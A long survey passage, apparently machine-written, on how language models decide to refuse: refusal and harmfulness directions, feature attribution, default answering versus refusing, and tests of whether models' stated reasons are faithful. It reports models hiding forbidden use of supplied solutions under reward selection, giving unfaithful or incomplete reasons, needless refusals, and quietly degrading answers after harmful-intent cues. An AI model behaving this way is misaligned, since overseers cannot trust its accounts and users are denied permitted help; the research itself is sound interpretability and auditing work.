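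They also divided each word's attribution by its frequency in English, to bring out unusual words. Suppose a word that makes up one in 1,000 words of English has an attribution of 0.40, and a word that makes up one in 100,000 has 0.02. Dividing gives scores of 400 and 2,000, so the rarer word ranks first even though it contributed a twentieth as much. This is reasonable for their purpose of finding new test prompts, but the scores no longer rank words by how much they contributed.

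In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (November 2026) measured the effect of words on the models themselves. They used 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, each consisting of a harm-related word and a neutral one, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added each word to the end of each prompt and recorded the activations just before the reply. They then subtracted the activations for the neutral word from those for the harm-related word, which removes whatever the two versions share. Averaging these differences over all 2,304 combinations of prompt and word pair gives one direction and largely cancels out effects specific to a single prompt or word.

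On new prompts with new words, the harm-related word moved the activations in this direction 95% of the time. Adding the direction to the activations raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points in eight models, while random directions of the same length changed it by at most 2 points. The direction therefore causally affects refusal.

Zhang and colleagues then used it to score a whole vocabulary of 71,583 words. They added each word to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse and measured the average shift towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. They made a second table of scores using 40 harmless prompts that the model almost never refuses. Adding the ten highest-scoring words from this table to other harmless prompts raised refusal by 37 points more than adding neutral words did.

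However, the rank correlation between the two tables was only 0.32. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile in one and the 70th in the other. Noise can't be the main reason, because tables made from two halves of the first set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95. A word's effect must depend heavily on the prompt around it, so a table of averages cannot explain a particular refusal. The effect also depends on the model. Correlations between the eight models' tables ranged from 0.29 to 0.81, although 60 words were in the top 1% of all eight.

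An attribution can correctly highlight the word that triggered a refusal without showing whether the model considered the word's meaning or reacted to it regardless of meaning. In 98.6% of the refusals that followed an added word, the reply treated the word as part of the request, so the model may have judged the changed request, perhaps wrongly.

A map of the model's attention would have been even less informative. In Qwen3.5-4B, attention just before the reply was no stronger for harm-related words than for neutral ones. The late layers' MLPs produced 73% of the shift towards refusal, and attention directly to the added word produced 1%.

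### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Most research on refusal directions starts from whole requests instead of single words. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the standard recipe, which comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024). The researchers run the model on 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests and save the activations at the last token of each prompt. They average the activations of each group in layer $\ell$ and divide the difference by its length:

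$$\hat r_\ell=\frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_\ell^{\text{harmless}}}{\big\|\bar h_\ell^{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\big\|}.$$

With only two activations per prompt, the averages might be $(4,3)$ for harmful requests and $(1,-1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the refusal direction $\hat r_\ell$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A new request with activations $(3,2)$ scores $0.6\times3+0.8\times2=3.4$. The average harmful request scores 4.8 and the average harmless one −0.2, so the new one looks more like those the model refuses. Adding a multiple of $\hat r_\ell$ to the activations for a harmless request can make the model refuse it.

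The recipe may not isolate the model's judgement of harm, because the model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers most of the harmless ones. The difference between the averages could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. It could also represent any other difference between the two sets of requests, such as their topics.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a little later because the chat format adds a few tokens after the request.

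At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request and compared it with the usual refusal direction.

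Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so the researchers couldn't tell the two apart by counting refusals. They devised what they call a reply-inversion test. After a request such as one for help with making a cake, the prompt asks whether the request could cause harm and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so that a word of refusal means the request is safe. The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

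The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the judgement of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because "No" is also a typical refusing word. In an example about making a bomb, Zhao and colleagues show that the refusal direction changes the normal answer, "Certainly", to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. They attribute the change to the refusal direction directly promoting words with a refusing meaning. This effect could hide a small increase in judged harm in the cake example. Asking the model to answer with neutral letters, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would avoid the problem.

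The angle between the two directions also suggests that they represent separate quantities. Their cosine similarity was about 0.1 in Llama 2, which is an angle of 84 degrees. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar value, 0.16, in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. But *HARC* (2026) found that the similarity varies from layer to layer, and that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions diverge most in the late layers. The two directions also come from different tokens, and a model might store the same information differently at each. The reply-inversion test is therefore better evidence than the angle.

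In GPT-OSS, the harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests by about 5 standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 0.6% of requests. As with any probe, this separation doesn't show that the refusal depends on the harmfulness score.

As with the warehouse robot, an operator who asks about a refused request has to choose between two questions. "Why is this request dangerous?" is about the harmfulness score at the end of the request, and "Why did the model not help?" is about the refusal score at the end of the prompt. When a refusal is needless, the harmfulness score may be low, and an explanation of why the model considered the request dangerous would then describe a judgement it never made.

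### Tracing a refusal back to earlier features

Once a researcher has a refusal direction, the next task is to find out what increases the score along it. A small experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B did this with gradients. The researchers took the refusal score in layer 15, $R=\hat r\cdot h_{15}$, and calculated how it would change with small changes to the activations $x$ in layer 5. They then used an SAE for layer 5, in which feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, and gave each feature the value

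$$d_i\cdot\nabla_x R,$$

added up over the tokens of the prompt. A high value means that a little more of the feature in layer 5 would raise the refusal score ten layers later.

One prompt asked for a strategy for hugging a person. Features for sexual content, sexual violence and domination were among those with the highest values, while features for social gestures and farewells had strongly negative values. When the researchers added the "sexual content" feature to the activations for the prompt, the model refused. When they added an "infectious disease" feature for a question about testing a new bacterium in the laboratory, the model refused and mentioned a dangerous pathogen.

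The model had answered all of these requests before anyone changed its activations, so the method found features that could have caused a refusal, not ones that did. A gradient can be large for a feature that is barely active, so the result doesn't mean that the model interpreted the hug as sexual. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand to be close to the border between answering and refusing, and expected the features for ordinary prompts to be harder to understand.

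Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced refusals by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP components with a network of 30 million features that approximately reproduces them. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced each other and the next word. They then changed groups of features in the original model to check the graph's predictions. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

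One prompt asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refuses because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, but it will advertise either product alone. The harm judgement requires both products, just as the robot example required both a person and full speed, so removing one product at a time would again attribute the whole judgement to each of them.

Lindsey and colleagues examined connections across prompts and found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in software, that are mostly active in ordinary text. These activate more general "harmful request" features, which are mostly active in conversations and in turn activate features for refusing. The researchers suggest that the model learned about many separate harms from its general training text, and that later training connected them to refusal.

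On this account, a judgement of harm can start from many features, while the decision to refuse depends on fewer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results consistent with this. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions that it normally answers correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The model did not openly refuse, so an auditor who only counted refusals would have missed the drop.

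A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, but the attention heads that normally select this option no longer did so reliably. Goel and colleagues traced most of the effect to one feature that in other contexts is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. A feature for detecting harm was also involved, but changing it had less consistent effects. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than the response to it, but note that their features don't capture all of the model's activations.

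*harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of the open language model OLMo, reports that different kinds of harm have related directions but do not share a single one. A good explanation of a harm judgement may therefore have to name the kind of harm. Helpfulness probably varies as much, but these studies did not look for directions for different kinds of help. The OLMo paper also warns that a direction can do well on familiar data by picking up superficial wording.

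### One refusal direction or several

Refusals vary more than a single direction suggests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concerned requests that are too incomplete to answer, require abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a human being. One category covered needless refusals.

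In Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The safety categories formed one cluster, and refusals over missing abilities or information formed another. The exact values depend on the method. Most of the directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes them look more alike, though noise from averaging only 32 prompts has the opposite effect.

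All 11 directions had nearly the same effect on refusal when the researchers added them to the activations. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless requests. The wording of the refusals differed. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced statements that it is not a person, and the safety directions produced remarks about harm or illegality.

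This could mean that all the directions lead to a single mechanism for refusing, but strong interventions would hide most differences even if there were several mechanisms. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing the activations 100 units along one also moves them 50 units along the other. Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 in Gemma, and the part that the directions share may have been enough to cause a refusal on its own.

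Joad and colleagues found a small core of SAE features that many kinds of refusal share, and a longer list of features specific to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. The core features would help show that a model is refusing, and the specific ones what kind of refusal it is. But a specific feature might affect only the wording of a reply, so finding one doesn't prove that it contributed to the decision to refuse.

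Feature labels are again unreliable. A language model wrote them from example prompts, and it labelled several core features as related to harm on one benchmark and to missing abilities on another. An auditor who saw only the harm-related prompts might conclude that such a feature detects harm, when it may be active in refusals of any kind.

### When a model reasons before it refuses

Most of these experiments measure activations at a fixed point just before the reply, which makes sense for a model that answers immediately. Zhang and colleagues switched off written reasoning in the Qwen models they tested, so the reply followed directly. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought first, so the refusal score at the end of the prompt might reflect only an initial leaning.

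The model could still judge harm early. In GPT-OSS, harmful and harmless requests are clearly separated at the end of the request, before the model has written anything. The model might detect harm at that point but not settle on refusing or answering until several paragraphs later. An explanation of the early harm score would then show why the model judged the request dangerous but leave out some of the causes of the refusal.

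To find where a model settles on refusal, a researcher could stop its reasoning after each sentence and sample 50 continuations from that point. Suppose 30% of the continuations end in refusal after the fourth sentence and 96% after the fifth. The researcher would then apply attribution or patching to the fifth sentence. If the share instead rises gradually from 30% to 96% over twenty sentences, no single sentence accounts for the decision, and an explanation has to cover the whole passage. The researcher should also test requests that the model answers, because reasoning can turn an initial leaning towards refusal into an answer.

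### Why a default is hard to explain

All these methods start from refusals and look for their causes. Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) looks for the causes of answers as well. Kazei asked small models 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. A model that doesn't have the answer can refuse by saying so, or it can confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). These refusals concern missing knowledge rather than harm, but they allow a comparison between refusing and answering.

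Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, refused 147 times and confabulated 402 times. A probe on its activations before the first word of the reply distinguished refusals from confabulations 7.4 percentage points better than the best classifier that used only the question. Refusals therefore differed from confabulations partly in the model's activations, not just in the wording of the questions.

Kazei then searched an SAE with 32,768 features. Feature 2191 was active in every refusal and promoted the word "As", which began nearly all of them ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). When he added this feature to the activations for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first word became one that starts a refusal in all 30 cases. He found no such feature for confabulation. The features most strongly associated with wrong answers concerned topics, phrasing and answer format.

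Feature 2191 explains less than these results suggest. It was also active in 49% of the wrong answers, about 197 cases, so leaving out correct answers, only 43% of the replies in which it was active were refusals. It also mostly affects the first word of the reply. When Kazei pushed the model towards a refusing start, only about a third of the replies went on to refuse, and the rest went on to answer. Making the reply begin with a refusing phrase had the same result.

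The failure to find a feature for confabulation is also limited evidence. Kazei searched one dictionary at one layer, and that dictionary captured only half of the variance in the activations. The dictionary also came from the base model, before it was trained into a chat model. As in the DeepMind experiment on harmful intent, a concept can be missing from an SAE's dictionary and still be present in the model.

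Refusals may have clearer features simply because they are more alike. The 147 refusals began in almost the same way, so one feature for a common opening could be active in all of them. The openings of answers vary with the question, and may be a name, a date or a title. This difference has nothing to do with harm. If a model began every helpful answer with "Certainly", an SAE would probably also have a clear feature for that.

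Kazei gives another explanation, which is that this model attempts an answer by default and refuses only when something departs from the normal case. A simple formula shows why that matters. Suppose a model refuses when

$$R=b+\sum_i w_i f_i$$

is above zero, where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its effect on refusal and $b$ is a constant. If $b$ is negative, the model answers by default. If $b$ is positive, it refuses by default.

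| Default | Request | Active feature and its contribution | $R$ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| answer ($b=-3$) | how to build a weapon | weapon, +5 | 2 | refusal |
| answer ($b=-3$) | how to bake a cake | none | −3 | answer |
| refuse ($b=3$) | which sport a famous player plays | familiar name, −5 | −2 | answer |
| refuse ($b=3$) | which sport an unknown person plays | none | 3 | refusal |

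An attribution explains the refusal in the first row by the weapon and the answer in the third by the familiar name. In the other two rows every feature contributes zero, which leaves only the constant. The constant is the same for every request, so the explanation is correct but contains nothing specific to the request being explained. The warehouse robot has the same problem. The presence of a person explains why it braked, but an empty aisle has no such feature to explain why it kept going.

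A default result occurs because everything that could have changed it is absent. The cake request contained no weapon, poison, stolen password or threat. With millions of features, anyone explaining the result would have to choose among millions of absences. This argument doesn't depend on harm, because the default can be to answer or to refuse.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses factual questions by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active in any conversation unless something suppresses it. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball". When they inhibited the "known answer" features, the model's reply sometimes suggested uncertainty. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented-sounding name, nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features,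 and the model apologized.

The table simplifies the real network. Features for unfamiliar names also contributed to the refusal about Batkin, although they too seem to be active by default for any name. Activating them in the question about Jordan was not enough to produce a refusal, and the other interventions worked only when they were very strong. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

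A confabulated answer did have an identifiable cause in this model. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known one that he did not write. Several features for known people and known answers were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. The default argument predicts that a confabulation would have an identifiable cause in Haiku but not in Qwen3-1.7B, because it departs from the default only in Haiku. Haiku's 30 million features, compared with Qwen's 32,768, could also explain the difference.

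Even small models can differ in whether they refuse or answer by default. On questions about events after its training data ended, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of those it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B refused only about a third. Kazei suggests that post-training determines the default. A single model could also refuse by default when it lacks a fact and answer by default when a request might be harmful, so an auditor needs to establish the default for each model and kind of request before comparing explanations.

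Lindsey and colleagues studied a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a disguised request for dangerous information, then stopped after one sentence. Their graph showed which features had produced the first words, mostly simple ones for grammar and copying. But they write that the graph "fails to tell us why a refusal circuit didn't activate". They call this a general shortcoming of their method, whose graphs show only active features.

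The researchers made progress by comparing the disguised request with a plain version, which the model had refused. A feature that combined the dangerous object with the idea of making it was active in the plain version but not yet at the start of the disguised one. When they activated that feature, the model's "harmful request" features became active too. They could not have found this explanation from the graph of the disguised request alone.

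The same approach works with the formula. If feature $i$ has the value $f_i'$ in a similar request that the model refused, it contributes $w_i(f_i-f_i')$ to the difference between the two requests. When the cake request is compared with the weapon request, the missing weapon feature contributes $5\times(0-1)=-5$, which explains why the model answered. Yuan, Nie and colleagues made suitable pairs by changing many of their requests as little as possible to make them harmful. For example, they changed a request about how to strangle Christmas lights to be about a person.

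The explanation then depends on the comparison, as it did with baselines for attribution. If we compare the request with the one about a person, the explanation is that the model answers because the target is a string of lights; if we compare it with a request to strangle a dog, the explanation is that no animal is involved. Both explanations can be faithful, so a researcher should choose the comparison before looking at the result.

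Gradients are another way to account for inactive features, because they don't multiply a feature's effect by its activity. In the formula, the gradient for the weapon feature is 5 even when the feature is inactive. The experiment on hugging could therefore find reasons for a refusal that had not taken place. The drawback is that the gradient method gives a value to every feature in the dictionary, including many that no similar request would activate.

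Sometimes the relevant signal is present but has no effect on the reply. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied mathematics and coding questions that have no valid answer, in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' activations contained a usable signal that the question was unanswerable, yet the models often answered confidently. According to the paper, the mechanism for safety refusals doesn't use this signal. An attribution for the answer would correctly give the signal little weight, so a reader wouldn't learn of it. A probe would find the signal but couldn't show by itself why it had no effect.

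Researchers could test the default argument by training two copies of a model on the same requests. One copy would answer everything except a list of forbidden topics, and the other would refuse everything except a list of approved topics. Both would begin refusals with the same standard wording. If the argument is right, refusals should have the clearer features in the first copy, and answers should have them in the second. If refusals had the clearer features in both copies, their uniform wording would be a more likely explanation than the default.

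## The reasons a model gives for refusing

People who use a language model don't see its activations. They usually get a sentence or two of explanation when it refuses and none when it helps. Few users ask the model to justify an answer, because it already gives them what they wanted, but a refusal leaves them wondering what to do next. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

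Training also teaches models to give reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each refusal in safety-training data into a refusing statement and a rationale. Models trained only on the rationales complied with more harmless requests that look harmful, so the rationales affect what a model refuses as well as how it words the refusal.

Some safety filters have this imbalance built in. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, which checks prompts before they reach a language model. It writes a short case for the prompt being safe and another for it being unsafe, compares them and gives a verdict. It quotes the offending phrases when the verdict is "unsafe", but gives only the fixed text "safe prompt" when the verdict is "safe", so an operator never learns which words made a prompt look harmless.

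When Islam and colleagues deleted the quoted phrases, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. They tested only correct "unsafe" verdicts. They did not delete other phrases for comparison, so some of the fall may be due to damaging the prompt. The longer written comparison was less dependable. In about 15% of 200 cases it did not agree with the filter's own verdict, possibly because a 40-token limit cut some comparisons short.

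### Four kinds of reason

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Qwen family. The models complied at least partly in 21% of cases and wrote a refusal in 77%. A language model sorted the refusals by the stated reason, and its labels matched human labels in 94% of 77 test cases.

| Reason | What the model writes | Share of refusals |
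| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics | the request is harmful, illegal or improper | 70% |
| None | a refusal without a substantive reason | 23% |
| Policy | its rules or guidelines don't allow it | 6% |
| Inability | it lacks the tools, knowledge or experience | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, Llama-3.1-8B in 77% and Llama-3.1-70B in 68%. GPT-4o and the two Llama models are older, and their refusals are rather formulaic.

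These categories describe how a refusal is worded, and training can change the wording without changing the decision to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 0–4%. A model that cites ethics and one that cites its guidelines may be reacting to the same thing in the request.

The reason also tends to come too late to have caused the refusal. Only 3% of the refusals included a reason specific to the request before the first refusing phrase. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that follows "I can't help with that" did not produce those words, although both may have the same cause. Yamaguchi and colleagues found, however, that the chain of thought a reasoning model writes before it replies does influence the decision.

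Developers may also want a model to give an incomplete reason for refusing. Anthropic's published instructions let Claude say that a request touches on child-exploitation material without identifying which of its terms indicate this, because confirming such terms would help people find the material.

Li and colleagues recorded no reasons when models complied, so their results can't show whether models justify helping better than they justify refusing.

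### One test for a risk score and a recommendation

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested the reasons models give for both kinds of judgement. They had eight models (counting GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning) rate the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5 and choose the best of 13 financial advisors for 100 invented clients. Each time, the model named the three factors it said had influenced it most.

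The researchers then changed one factor at a time. A factor's necessity score is the share of repeated trials in which changing it changed the output. Its sufficiency score is the share in which the output stayed the same when they kept that factor and removed the others. An explanation counts as incomplete if it leaves out a factor that scores higher than the weakest factor it names.

| | Risk of a prompt | Choice of advisor |
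| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Explanations that omit a more necessary factor | 26% | 58% |
| Explanations that omit a more sufficient factor | 9% | 58% |

The explanations of risk look better on every line, but their task was easier because each prompt contained only three or four risks, while each client had 18 factors. If no two scores were equal, a model that named three factors at random would omit a stronger one almost every time with 18 factors, in 75% of cases with four and never with three. If half the prompts had four risks, guessing would therefore omit a stronger factor for about 37% of prompts and nearly 100% of clients. Relative to guessing, the explanations of risk were slightly worse than those about clients on necessity (26%, against 37% for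 guessing) and better on sufficiency (9%, against 37%). The sufficiency result is doubtful, because single risks rarely reproduced the original score. This probably produced many ties at zero, and a tie doesn't count as an omission.

In their risk explanations, models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the score. A reviewer who counted the stated reasons would therefore misjudge which ones affect the score most.

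Reasons for ordinary answers can be just as misleading. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a Claude model answered medical questions. A patient's mental status on arrival affected its answers more than any other factor (an effect of 0.32, against 0.10 for the next largest) but never appeared in its explanations.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows how training could encourage misleading explanations. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, with instructions not to use the solutions. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, but the share of responses that disclosed using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy was 15 points lower when the book contained an unrelated solution, so the model was using the answer. The reward model scores only the text, so an explanation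 that hides the violation scores higher than one that discloses it. A refusal with a respectable but false reason could benefit in the same way, though the study did not test refusals.

A model's stated reasons are still useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's own explanations help predict what it will do when the question changes. They help more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models are stronger.

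### True reasons that don't help

A reason can also be true but useless to the person who receives it. Arunkumar studied this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) with seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. A program applied the rules and denied a request, and a language model that could see the rules explained the denial. Arunkumar could then use the program to check exactly whether changing the facts in the explanation could reverse the decision.

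In one example, a family applying for public housing has net assets over $100,000 and owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone bars admission, but the language model Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as a reason.

| Net assets | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| over the limit | yes | denied |
| under the limit | yes | denied |
| over the limit | no | denied |
| under the limit | no | admitted |

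The family starts in the first row. If it follows the explanation, it moves to the second row and is denied again. The explanation was correct, but it also needed to mention the home.

The general condition is simple. Let $R_1,\dots,R_k$ be the reasons for a denial, each a smallest set of facts that is enough to cause it, and let $C$ be the facts in the explanation that the person could change. Changing them can reverse the decision only if

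$$C\cap R_j\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every } j.$$

The explanation has to include at least one fact from every reason. In the housing example the reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation with $C$ = {assets} misses the second. A single reason is enough if it shares a fact with all the others, which happened in one of the seven rule systems. In the other six, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons had no single reason that was enough.

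Arunkumar drew 60 denials from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with only one, and had 20 models explain each denial with several reasons five times. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated a true reason, the person would still have been denied however they changed the facts mentioned. The table shows the range within each group of models.

| Models | Lowest share still denied | Highest share still denied |
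| --- | --- | --- |
| Five frontier models | 1% (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol) | 9% (GPT-6 Luna) |
| Four open models, 27–32 billion parameters | 2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 59% (Gemma-3-27B) |
| Eleven open models, 8–21 billion parameters | 33% (Ministral-3-14B) | 79% (Gemma-3-12B) |

Frontier models did worse when a denial had more reasons. With four or more, changing the facts the models cited could reverse the denial in 84% of cases on average. Asking for every rule that caused the denial helped most of the open models considerably. For Gemma-3-12B, the share of explanations that could reverse a denial rose from 23% to 84%.

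These figures are also optimistic because they count an explanation as useful if any change to the facts it cites would work. When three of the smaller models told people specifically what to change, following the advice exactly worked only 17–21% of the time.

Checking whether a model's reasons are true doesn't identify useless explanations. Three language models rated 84–89% of the explanations as correct, and their ratings hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When one of them, GPT-6 Luna, judged whether acting on each explanation would work, it ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time.

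Under the same rules, a family with assets under the limit and no home is approved only because both facts hold. Changing either fact would reverse the approval, so any true reason for it passes a test that changes one fact. A true reason for a denial can fail that test if a second fact also rules the family out, just as removing one of two hazards left the robot's harm score unchanged. This difference comes from a rule that denies a request for any single failed condition, but an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model explains approvals more faithfully. The pattern reverses under a rule that grants a request if any one of several permits applies.

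A model that refuses a request if any part of it looks dangerous works like the housing rules. Its reasons for refusing would fail the test more often than its reasons for helping, but they would be no less true.

### Supplying what a rejected option lacked

In the housing study, the language model explained a decision that a program had made. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models that made the choice themselves. The candidates were answer options in a quiz, such as films and people, not job applicants.

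In one test, Rastogi asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two films had the director who died later. The model picked one of six options and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to that profile and asked again, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When the added sentence was about something else, the model kept its first choice.

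That was a clear success, but the overall results were mixed. In the first experiment, with three models and about 380 questions, the missing fact made the model switch to the edited option in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than 5% of the questions. With six options instead of four, the counts were 32 and 15, and with three other models they were 10 and 6. Neither difference was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

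The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to one of the options. With six options, there were 36 cases where the model switched to the option it had named when the sentence was added there, but did not switch to an option it had not mentioned when the same sentence was added to that one instead. The reverse happened in 9 cases. Editing a near-winner can apparently change the choice whatever the edit contains. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the model also wrongly claimed that a profile lacked something.

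Rastogi tested only rejections. A matching test of acceptances would take the fact that the model gave as its reason for choosing an option, remove it from that option's profile, and ask the model to choose again. The study also leaves open whether the stated reason caused the original choice, because asking again produces a new decision.

Housing rules and film quizzes involve no judgement of harm, so these percentages don't measure how often a model's reasons for refusing are wrong. A refusal can still have several causes, each sufficient on its own, and each edit still needs to be compared with an irrelevant one. The advice serves a different purpose, however. A family can honestly reduce its assets, but a list of every change that would get a harmful request accepted would mostly help people disguise the request. Arunkumar gives a similar warning about access to computer systems.

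### Change one fact and ask again

An auditor can test a written reason without access to the model's activations. Suppose a user asks how to open a colleague's locked filing cabinet, and the model refuses because the cabinet isn't the user's. The auditor changes only the owner, asks again and counts refusals. The auditor also changes a detail that the reason doesn't mention, as a control. With 20 attempts at each version, the results might be:

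| Request | Refusals out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| A colleague's filing cabinet | 18 |
| The user's own filing cabinet | 3 |
| A colleague's desk drawer | 17 |

Changing the owner lowered refusals by 14 more than changing the furniture, so the stated fact affects the decision. It may not be the whole reason, and the test doesn't show how the model's internal features produce the refusal.

To test a reason for complying, the auditor starts with the request about the user's own cabinet. The model will probably answer without giving a reason, so the auditor has to ask for one. It is best to ask after the answer, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that requesting an explanation along with an answer can make the answer worse. If the stated reason is that the user owns the cabinet, the auditor changes the owner to a colleague, so the same two requests test both the reason for refusing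 and the reason for helping. If the stated reason is that the method can't damage the lock, the auditor specifies that the user wants a method that could. If refusals stay at about 3 out of 20, the reason for helping has failed, although the reason for refusing passed.

If the model still refuses after the auditor changes the fact it gave as its reason, the auditor needs a second round of tests. Suppose the model's stated reason is that the cabinet belongs to a colleague, but the user also wants to copy the colleague's medical records, and the model still refuses when the cabinet belongs to the user. The auditor then changes only the purpose, and after that both facts together. If the model stops refusing only when both facts change, each fact was enough by itself to cause a refusal, and the stated reason was true but incomplete. If it stops refusing when only the purpose changes, it gave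 the wrong reason.

Some reasons, such as "This request is harmful" and "safe prompt", can't be tested this way because they don't mention any fact that the auditor could change. The auditor should report how many such reasons the model gives for refusing and for answering, because leaving them out would favour whichever side has the vaguer reasons. The sample should also include needless refusals, which may make up most refusals where real harms are rare.

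Each attempt needs a new conversation, because an earlier refusal can affect later attempts. Anthropic, for example, instructs Claude to treat the rest of a conversation with extreme caution after a child-safety refusal. Each test also needs repeating. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence. If a model refuses a request half the time, changing even an irrelevant fact will seem to reverse a refusal in about half of single attempts.
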